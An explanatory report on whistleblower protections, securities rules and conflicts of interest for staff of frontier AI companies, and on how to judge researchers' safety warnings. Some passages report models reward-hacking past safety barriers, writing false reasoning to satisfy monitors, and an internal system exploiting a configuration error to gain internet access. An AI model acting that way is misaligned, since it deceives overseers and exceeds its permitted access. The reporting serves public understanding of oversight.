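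Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and inform officers and directors at least quarterly, but need not inform any whom the report accuses, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. This could help a report reach OpenAI's SSC without relying on each manager to pass it on.

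Retaliation includes demotion, pay cuts and unwelcome reassignment as well as dismissal, according to CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026). A covered employee who sues must show that their report contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. If the employee wins, the court can award attorney's fees, according to the California Legislature's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*.

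Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the protections are not good enough as written, though the state could improve them through how it interprets the law. Before they speak, employees have to decide whether their job and the danger meet the legal definitions, and they may lose their protection if they are wrong.

### Federal, New York and EU law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill gives staff no protection unless Congress passes it. It would cover more people than California's SB 53 and more dangers, including security weaknesses that could let someone steal an advanced model.

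New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It contains no whistleblower protections, so staff in New York have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers employees in every industry.

The European Union's general Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Each member state implements it through its own law. Google DeepMind's staff in London cannot rely on the directive, because the United Kingdom has separate whistleblower legislation.

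| Law | Who it covers | Protected disclosures | Permitted recipients | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees; wider rights for those who handle critical safety risks | Breaches of the act; for covered employees, also catastrophic risks | State attorney general; federal authorities; managers; colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem | Lawsuit, court orders, attorney's fees |
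| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Employees and independent contractors | AI security weaknesses; breaches of federal law; failure to respond to substantial and specific dangers | Regulators; law enforcement; Congress; managers and internal investigators | Complaint to the Department of Labor, then court; reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| Labor Law section 740 (New York, alongside the RAISE Act) | Current and former employees; some independent contractors | Suspected breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Managers; public bodies, usually after an attempt to tell the employer | Lawsuit; reinstatement, back pay, attorney's fees, sometimes punitive damages |
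| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | Workers in a broad sense, including contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Internal channels; competent authorities; the public under certain conditions | National courts; interim relief and compensation; the employer must justify the dismissal |

The directive protects people who go public if they first reported the breach to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time. It also protects people who go public without reporting first if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent danger, or that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or do little about the breach.

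### A researcher who writes to an outside safety group

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco finds that a model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, but her managers plan to release it anyway. She sends the unpublished results to a nonprofit that evaluates AI models but has no contract with her employer.

She has probably broken her confidentiality agreement and the company's leaks policy, but not necessarily a non-disparagement clause, since she may have sent only data. The Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't protect her, because the nonprofit is neither a government official nor her lawyer.

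SB 53 doesn't protect the message either. She is probably a covered employee and has good reason to fear a catastrophe, but the law's list of permitted recipients doesn't include private safety groups. For the same reason, neither the federal bill nor New York's section 740 would protect it. Nolan reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI knew of no law protecting the kind of disclosure OpenAI alleged in October, and thought that probably none should.

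If the same researcher worked in an EU country and the planned release would breach the AI Act, she could report it to the authorities or, under certain conditions, publish the results. A private message to one expert group is harder to fit into either category, so she might have clearer protection for publishing her results than for sharing them privately with the people best able to check them.

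In California, she could instead send the results to the state attorney general or a federal authority. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which employs people who understand such tests, would probably count as a federal authority. If she wrote to both the nonprofit and the attorney general, the company could not lawfully dismiss her for writing to the attorney general, but it could try to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway for writing to the nonprofit.

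The result would also differ if her employer had hired the nonprofit as an assessor and authorised her to share test results with it. She would then be doing her job, as Korbak says he was. Her position would depend on the company's rules and on what she could prove she was told to do, so she would be wise to get her instructions in writing.

Legislators could reasonably leave private groups off the list, because a regulator has legal duties to protect trade secrets, while a nonprofit may have weak security or employ someone who later joins a rival. But officials may lack the time or expertise to judge a technical warning, which is why the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Legislators could address much of the concern about trade secrets by naming approved organisations and requiring them to keep secrets.

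### Speech around a stock market listing

When a company prepares to sell shares to the public, securities law also limits what it can say. Investors are supposed to rely on the prospectus, so the company may not stir up interest in the shares through other publicity. It generally may not offer the shares to the public before it files its registration documents with the SEC, and between filing and the sale, written offers must take the form of an approved prospectus. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly enough to include an enthusiastic interview. If the company breaks these rules, the SEC may delay the listing and buyers may be able to demand their money back. In 2004, Google had to add a Playboy interview with its founders to its prospectus.

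These rules are meant to stop hype, and they apply to the company and people who speak for it. A researcher who warns in her own name that a model is dangerous is not really offering shares for sale. Company lawyers may still tell all staff to say nothing, even about safety, because outsiders cannot always tell a personal opinion from a company statement. The company is also liable for false or misleading claims in its prospectus, and a researcher who publicly contradicts the prospectus could give investors evidence for a lawsuit.

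Companies often extend this *quiet period* until 25 days after trading begins, which for Anthropic would be mid-December 2026. They can usually still make ordinary announcements about products and research during this time, so a company cannot plausibly blame securities law for withholding every safety finding.

Once a company's shares are publicly traded, an employee who knows of a serious, unpublished flaw may not sell shares because of it or tip off someone else so they can sell. The company must not give selected investors important information before the public gets it. That rule applies mainly to senior executives and staff who deal with investors, and it doesn't forbid a researcher from briefing an assessor who has promised confidentiality.

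None of these limits can stop staff from going to the SEC. If a prospectus claims that a company tests its models thoroughly and a researcher knows it does not, she can report this as possible securities fraud. She may receive 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties if they exceed $1 million. Anthropic's listing also brought its staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. OpenAI's staff will gain the same protection if their company lists. But the Act only protects employees who reasonably believe that the company has misled investors, so a researcher whose employer has disclosed in its prospectus that a model is dangerous would need protection from another law.

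## Public warnings by company scientists

A scientist who warns the public about AI without revealing secrets does not need a whistleblower law. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a lead alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His employer sells AI, which might make his warning more believable, because he is criticising his own industry's product, or less believable, because a technology that powerful also sounds worth buying.

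### Two readings

On one reading, the scientists are being candid. They have seen models that nobody outside the company has seen, and they speak up although they could lose money or their jobs.

The warnings can be read as serving the company's interests. According to Axios, critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI hype their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that favours the companies already in the lead. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) dismisses the warnings as "AI FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). Warnings may also help companies recruit and keep staff. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that companies fear losing staff who conclude that they work for "the bad guys". A company whose scientists talk openly about danger can reassure such people.

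| | If the scientist is candid at a cost | If the warning serves the company |
|---|---|---|
| What the scientist describes | Specific failings, including the employer's own | The technology's great power, with few details of failings |
| What the scientist risks | Shares, a job or standing with colleagues | Little |
| Which rules the scientist supports | Rules that would also slow the employer | Rules that the employer already meets or that mainly burden rivals |
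| When the warning comes | After alarming results, even at a bad time for business | Near a launch, a funding round or a share sale |

A scientist may sincerely warn the public, and the company may promote the same warning because it impresses investors. Whether the scientist is sincere or self-interested does not settle whether the warning is right.

### Scientists who spoke after leaving

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 after about ten years there. He feared that AI would become more intelligent than people and escape their control. He said he had left so he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google, and that Google had acted very responsibly. Google replied that it remained committed to a responsible approach. Hinton was 75, so he probably gave up little by leaving. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower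 gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) makes a similar point about researchers who left Google over safety after years there and presumably owned vested stock.

Two researchers left AI companies in the same week of February 2026. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, according to *AI researchers resign from Anthropic and OpenAI citing safety concerns*. In an essay for The New York Times, she argued that people confide in ChatGPT and that advertising built on those conversations could manipulate them. OpenAI had said that advertisements would not influence the chatbot's answers. Her warning, which concerned a publicly visible decision, is hard to read as marketing because she was attacking a new source of revenue.

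Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned on 9 February. He said the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI and bioweapons, and he planned to study poetry. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* made fun of his letter, which had footnotes and cited a work on a new mythology of love. His claim is so broad that readers can hardly check it. It is unclear what he or Hitzig gave up by leaving.

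Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more attention. Coxon, 27, had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he wrote in a post that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing to build AI that improves itself. The post had more than 115 million views within a day or so.

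Of these warnings, Coxon's is the hardest to explain by financial interest. He left Anthropic after four months, and its shares start to vest after six, so he gave up all of his. The first would have vested shortly before the company's listing in November. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI as well.

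Coxon's criticism of Anthropic's conduct was milder than the headlines, and his warning was mainly a forecast based on the incentives he had seen at work. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought that staff sometimes used an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to help justify pressing ahead. According to The Next Web, he did not call either company's safety work fake, but he considered it inadequate for the pressure it was under.

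In the best-known reply from inside Anthropic, Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct but added that he believed the company was "trying its best". KEYT reports that Coxon's post gained attention after Hubinger, a more senior colleague, weighed in. On the day of the listing, Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters. A spokesperson told Nolan, who reported on the protest and other criticism, that Anthropic wanted to prove that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed, so that its rivals would compete on safety.

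David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, made a more practical complaint when he quit in October. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but that this no longer worked as AI grew more capable. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which plan slowly and build in layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He praised his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but thought OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care.

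OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The attack on Hugging Face supports Robinson's diagnosis, and OpenAI did not dispute that the changes it listed were needed. The public does not know what Robinson gave up by leaving.

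### Scientists who spoke in post

Scientists who leave a company can speak more freely than those who stay, because they have less to lose. But their knowledge of the newest models soon goes out of date.

Three days after OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist published a warning on its website. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place, and suggested that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce those standards.

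Pachocki also explained why it was getting harder to supervise models by reading their chain of thought. Models now mix their private reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages during training. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. This specific admission about a product that had just gone on sale agrees with OpenAI's published tests of Astra, which is evidence that he was being candid. However, he also told readers that Astra was "significantly better aligned" than its predecessor, which helps to sell it.

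His essay is less reassuring about what OpenAI will do. He wrote that the company was steering its research towards AI that improves itself because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier, though he did not think greatly accelerating this research was right for the field as a whole. The best argument he saw for quickly training much smarter models was the need for defences against other AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, OpenAI reported on the day the essay was published that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays for each human workday. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called the essay an excellent warning, but noted that companies had so far mostly steered towards self-improving AI rather than away from it.

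Pachocki does not seem to have suffered for speaking candidly. Freedom Bunker reports that in November he published a second essay, in which he called for common limits across the industry, and that Altman praised it as the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. A chief scientist with that much support risks far less than a researcher who gives up unvested shares.

Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, went further than Pachocki in warning about his own employer. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on how people can oversee very capable AI, added that more senior employees were generally more worried. Four days after Coxon resigned, Hubinger backed Amodei's call for slower development.

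Hubinger had some protection, because Amodei agreed with him about the danger and the company's prospectus later warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks". But companies also list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, and few would want a lead researcher to announce that the company lacks a plan. Hubinger apparently kept his job, since Freedom Bunker still described him in late November as working at Anthropic. Axios called the warnings of Coxon, Hubinger and Marks "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it reckless not to take them seriously.

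### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a short joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list from that day (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later reached 1,386. Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki, Hubinger and Coxon signed.

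The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development, particularly once AI automates AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

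The scientists argued that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory. Each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even if all would prefer that everyone slowed down. Both a frightened researcher and a company that wanted to look responsible without losing sales would therefore ask for coordination, and readers can't tell from the statement's wording which motive is behind it.

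The companies' support for the statement makes signing it weaker evidence of courage. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Even so, 267 people on the first day's list, almost a quarter, signed anonymously. Some may have wanted privacy, but others may have doubted that their employer's approval would last. Jasmine Wang signed under her own name, and OpenAI dismissed her in October for reasons it did not link to the statement.

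The number of signatories is better evidence that worry is widespread. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that such agreement among bitter rivals was striking. Some signatories were less cautious than the text. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that companies had to slow the race "to survive". His colleague Alex Zhao feared that governments would tolerate catastrophic risks rather than fall behind. These personal remarks are better evidence of the signatories' views than the text, which OpenAI helped to word.

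### Staff fears about unreleased models

Five days after Anthropic's listing, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources told Axios that a dangerous gap was opening between AI's power and people's control of it. According to the sources, Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models much more capable than those they sell, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some staff want to reserve such models for internal use, while others want to stop training new ones.

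The sources in Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) said that more capable models are better at reward hacking, even when that means getting past safety barriers. They said these models also show less of their reasoning, and sometimes write a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Several employees added that executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were, and feared that the executives would put profit ahead of safety.

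An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson said Anthropic could slow down or hold back a model even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to strengthen safety. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that might slow its releases. It had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal system exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Neither company has announced that it will stop releasing its frontier models.

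The timing counts against reading the warnings as marketing, because employees hoping to raise Anthropic's share price would be unlikely to choose this message in the first week of trading. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the shares fell below their offer price before the market opened that day, but nothing shows that the report caused the fall. Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't judge what they risked or whether they wanted to win an internal argument. Their claim about hidden reasoning matches Pachocki's essay and OpenAI's tests of Astra, but the public can't check their claim that unreleased models are much harder to control.

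Sceptics of these warnings may also have a financial interest. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called such fears a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*, but he also said that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, so a general slowdown in AI development would probably hurt its sales.

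### Anthropic's draft federal bill

A company's lobbying can show whether it acts on its scientists' warnings. According to Wiblin, Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal AI bill, and the text leaked. The bill would create a dedicated federal power to stop a company from training a catastrophically dangerous model. Wiblin objects that the government could almost never use this power.

The Secretary of Commerce would personally have to approve a detailed case and take it to one federal court in Washington. The government would have to establish an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause catastrophic harm, and prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would decide the case afresh, without deferring to the regulator. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove everything again to renew it. Wiblin doubts that even a credible 10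 per cent chance of human extinction in the next year would clearly count as "present or impending", the draft's wording. Tom's Hardware reports that the bill applies only if 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, a threshold close to the one in California's SB 53.

The draft would also stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Wiblin expects this to undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Another clause lists the states' power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. In the leaked text, this clause isn't connected to the part that overrides state law, so the states would keep this power, but Wiblin thinks the drafters meant to remove it.

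He accepts that Anthropic has a good reason to limit federal discretion, because some members of the Trump administration are hostile to the company and could use a broad power to extract political concessions. But he argues that the company could have left the power with the states, or let state attorneys general bring cases to the same court. Either change would let someone else act if the Secretary of Commerce refused.

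Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence of the draft. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, and attributed the problem to communication. According to Wiblin, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law, so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate whether companies have kill switches. It had not offered to let states halt training or deployment themselves. Wiblin's account of both the draft and the reply is that of a critic who openly campaigns for more public pressure on AI companies. His point about who may bring a case is still strong, because it concerns the bill's design and does not depend on Anthropic's motives.

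### Sincere scientists and company policy

Hubinger can sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone while his employer, Anthropic, promotes a bill that makes AI companies hard to stop. Different people work on research and legislation, and a researcher may not see a draft law until it leaks. Wiblin complains that Anthropic promoted this bill in a way that made it very hard for insiders to object.

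Competition can lead a scientist to make decisions that conflict with his own beliefs about safety. Pachocki considers the present course dangerous, but he directs research along it because he expects OpenAI to lose its influence otherwise. He may be right about that. But if every company's research head reasons this way, none of them will slow down, even if their concerns are sincere. The September pause and the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra are therefore better guides to what OpenAI will do than how worried its chief scientist is.

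### Tests of credibility

The easiest test of a warning's sincerity is what the scientist gave up to make it. Suppose that half of all scientists who might issue a warning are sincere. If sincere and insincere scientists are equally likely to sign a statement that their employer endorses, a signature is no evidence of sincerity. But if 5 per cent of the sincere scientists and only 0.5 per cent of the others would give up unvested shares to speak, there is about a 91 per cent chance that a scientist who does so is sincere. These numbers are illustrative, and the scientist may be giving up less than it seems, because a famous resignation can lead to speaking invitations or a new job.

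A specific claim is more useful than a general one because others can check it. Researchers with access to Astra can test whether its chain of thought has become less reliable. Nobody can test the claim that the world is in peril, or that there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years, an estimate compatible with almost any outcome in which people survive. Coxon's statement that Anthropic's shares vest after six months is trivial by comparison, but readers can check it, and it supports his account of what he gave up.

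Listeners can also compare the remedy a scientist proposes with what the employer asks of lawmakers. If the two agree, the warning may still be right, but it is not independent evidence for the company's policy. If they differ, the scientist is more credible and the company less so. For example, a named Anthropic researcher would be more credible if they publicly argued that a regulator should be able to stop a training run before the danger is imminent, because the company's draft would not give a regulator that power.

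It also matters whether colleagues are free to disagree in public, because when only one view is safe to express, outsiders can't tell how many people hold it. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence is a good sign that its staff have this freedom. The fear that OpenAI's October dismissals caused among its staff is worrying for the same reason. Criticizing a particular company decision is a harder test of this freedom than talking about the dangers of AI in general, which both companies' leaders also do. Wiblin has asked Anthropic's staff to speak out against the draft bill. If some do so under their own names and keep their jobs, outsiders will have more reason to believe the colleagues who defend the bill.

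## Disclosure, recusal and divestment

Jacob Coxon gave up his stake in Anthropic by resigning before his shares vested. Scientists who want to keep their jobs have to deal with the conflict of interest another way. The usual remedies, from weakest to strongest, are disclosure (telling those who rely on a judgement which interests may have influenced it), recusal (staying out of a particular decision) and divestment (giving up the shares or post that creates the conflict). Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, call disclosure the one constant across policies on conflicts of interest, but in several experiments it made advice worse.

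### The coin-jar experiment

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known of these experiments, in which 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University acted as either advisers or estimators. The estimators guessed the value of the coins in each of six jars, and earned more the closer they came. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away. The advisers could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

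In one group, advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate. In the other two, they earned more if it was too high, up to $5.50 for an estimate more than $5 above the true value. Only one of these two groups disclosed the conflict, in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion. All advisers also recorded their own best guess in private, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could measure how much they exaggerated. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports the full results.

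| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private guess | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
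| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. After the warning, the estimators trusted the advice somewhat less, but not enough to offset the extra $4 in the suggestions. The estimators made larger errors and earned less, while the advisers earned more, though both differences in pay narrowly missed statistical significance.

Cain acknowledges a weakness in the experiment. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the true value. The average guess in the disclosed group was almost exactly the jars' true average of $18.16, even though individual guesses were further off.

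A second experiment, with 261 people, used houses that had sold for an average of about $190,000. Estimators received detailed information about each house and kept the same adviser for four rounds, which gave the adviser a reputation to protect. Advisers with a conflict suggested an average of $236,137 if they kept it secret and $255,394 if they had to write out a disclosure by hand. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, but disclosure affected the two sides' pay much as it had before.

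The researchers offer two explanations, which Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers who expect the audience to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about biased advice once the audience has been warned, an effect called *moral licensing*. A head of safety who has declared a large shareholding might feel less need to correct for its influence.

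Readers have trouble using a warning even if nobody exaggerates. In another experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure 50 per cent too high or too low. Some learned that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The figure still pulled their answers towards it, and the warnings made no significant difference.

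Disclosure can put pressure on people to follow advice they distrust. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe experiments in which people worried that refusing the advice would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could refuse in private. A director who has to question a chief scientist in person doesn't have that privacy.

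### When disclosure works better

Advisers in these experiments could not refuse the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested what happens when advisers can refuse it. Their advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled, while the people they advised saw only a small corner of it. As before, advisers earned more if the other person guessed too high.

When advisers could not avoid the conflict of interest, disclosure again made their advice worse. Their average suggestion was 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 too high without it. The researchers then let advisers choose between the conflict and an arrangement that rewarded accuracy. Without disclosure, 63 per cent accepted the conflict, compared with 33 per cent of those who knew they would have to disclose it. When advisers had this choice, their average suggestion was 8 dots too high with disclosure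 and 62 too high without it. People who received advice with disclosure were also more likely to guess correctly.

Advisers who turned down the conflict of interest earned less on average than those who accepted it, and most gave an ethical reason for refusing. But advisers could earn at most $10 from the conflict, so the result is weak evidence of what someone with $10 million in shares would do.

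Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias if advisers can build a reputation, if clients can punish bad advice, or if a professional norm puts the client first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made it unrealistically easy to tell when an adviser was lying. In one of them, by Koch and Schmidt, many advisers gave figures outside a narrow range that they knew contained the correct one, and feedback exposed them. Doctors and financial advisers usually work with more uncertainty, so they can sincerely believe their own biased advice.

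Cain is defending his own earlier findings, and the article declares no conflicts of interest. That declaration is correct under Rodwin's narrow definition, which doesn't count a scholar's attachment to a theory. The objection is still a good one for AI. Whether a model has crossed a danger threshold often depends on how someone interprets an ambiguous test. A favourable interpretation would usually be honest, and colleagues would find it hard to prove when one wasn't.

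Competition for clients may also keep advisers honest. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete. A company's safety staff don't face this competition, because the public can't hire a different head of safety to examine an unreleased model.

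Disclosure is therefore likely to help most with conflicts a scientist can avoid, such as a paid advisory post at another company. It is less likely to help with shares that are part of an employee's ordinary pay. Disclosing those shares still gives outsiders a reason to ask for a second opinion, which the estimators in the experiments could not get.

### Undisclosed ties in an AI policy paper

In 2024, seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that lawmakers should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that would be hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues found that five of them had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had between them co-founded World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl. Casper and colleagues pointed out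 that future AI rules might affect each of these companies, and that a policymaker who knew about the ties might read the article very differently.

A disclaimer added to the article in October 2024 stated that several authors had "unlisted affiliations" besides their universities, and that the views were personal. Casper and colleagues do not accept this as disclosure, because it doesn't name those authors or the companies. A reader still can't tell whether the interest is a small consulting fee or a founder's stake. Cain describes the same problem in finance, where the broker Charles Schwab used a notice that it or its staff "may have" positions in the companies it wrote about. A client can't tell from such a notice whether Schwab or its staff have an interest in a particular recommendation.

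The omission doesn't make the argument wrong, and twelve people without such reported ties also signed. Casper and colleagues disagree with the argument, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in how its supporters presented it. But the missing information would have been easy to include, and readers could then have decided how much it mattered.

Academic publishers generally ask for more than this disclaimer. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires authors to declare who funded the work and any related financial activities outside it. Reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper, so the declaration appears only in the final version, where it helps readers but not the people who decide whether to accept the work. Medical journals that use the standard form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors also ask about relationships from the previous three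 years, which would include a scientist's recent job at an AI company.

Neither rule covers a policy paper that its authors post on their own website. Even where rules apply, they may achieve little if nobody checks compliance. Cain cites a 2001 survey in which scientific articles disclosed fewer than 1 per cent of conflicts.

### Paul Christiano's recusal

Recusal goes further than disclosure because it takes the person out of the decision. When Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, he was also a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The foundation said in its announcement that in his government role he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He would have little reason to do so if he had left CAISI, so the statement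 supports accounts that describe him as a current adviser.

The second part of the recusal also covers OpenAI's rivals. If Christiano were excluded only from evaluations of OpenAI's models, he could still help CAISI test a model from Anthropic or Google. He could then learn about a competitor's weaknesses, and an unfavourable result could help OpenAI.

But he was known in government for evaluating models. According to the Foundation, he had worked at CAISI and its predecessor on testing frontier models, including abilities that matter for national security. The government has therefore kept him as an adviser but lost his help with some of the work he knows best. The size of that loss depends on whether CAISI has other people with similar skills, and no public estimate of it exists.

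It is also unclear what he can still do there, because almost any federal standard for frontier models would affect OpenAI. If "OpenAI-related matters" includes such standards, he has little left to advise on, but if it covers only matters that concern OpenAI by name, he can help write rules that apply to the company he oversees.

The published recusal covers only his government work. It includes no rule for SSC discussions of a CAISI test of an OpenAI model, or of how to respond to a standard that his government colleagues are drafting. Recusal also doesn't stop him from using what he learned in either post. That would require a separate duty of confidentiality.

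Christiano did not discuss the recusal in his statement about joining, and he declined to endorse or criticise OpenAI's safety practices there. He did write that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control over AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce that risk if it did what was needed, and he wanted developers to slow down if necessary and share evidence about their safeguards.

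The statement makes it harder for OpenAI to present his appointment as approval, and gives outsiders a standard to hold him to if the SSC later accepts weak safeguards. But a conflict remains, because a person who joins a company to improve it has a reason to believe that it is improving, even if he gains no money.

### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, became chair of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, in 2022. In January 2025 he also became the Prime Minister's unpaid AI Opportunities Adviser, according to Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025). On 2 September 2026 the public learned that he was taking a senior post at Anthropic and intended to remain ARIA's chair.

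Chi Onwurah, who chairs Parliament's science and technology committee, wrote to the minister for AI two days later. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she described the Anthropic post as a global lobbying role and called the combination a "clear conflict of interest" because ARIA invests taxpayers' money in research that often involves AI. She asked how officials had assessed the conflict, what would keep ARIA's commercial information from reaching Anthropic, and whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal.

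Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. He said he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs another parliamentary committee, still wanted to know how the government had come to approve the arrangement. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he asked whether officials had considered how it would look to the public and whether the government would publish their assessment. He also noted that, according to Anthropic, Clifford would recuse himself from any ARIA business that concerned the company, under an arrangement with the department responsible for ARIA.

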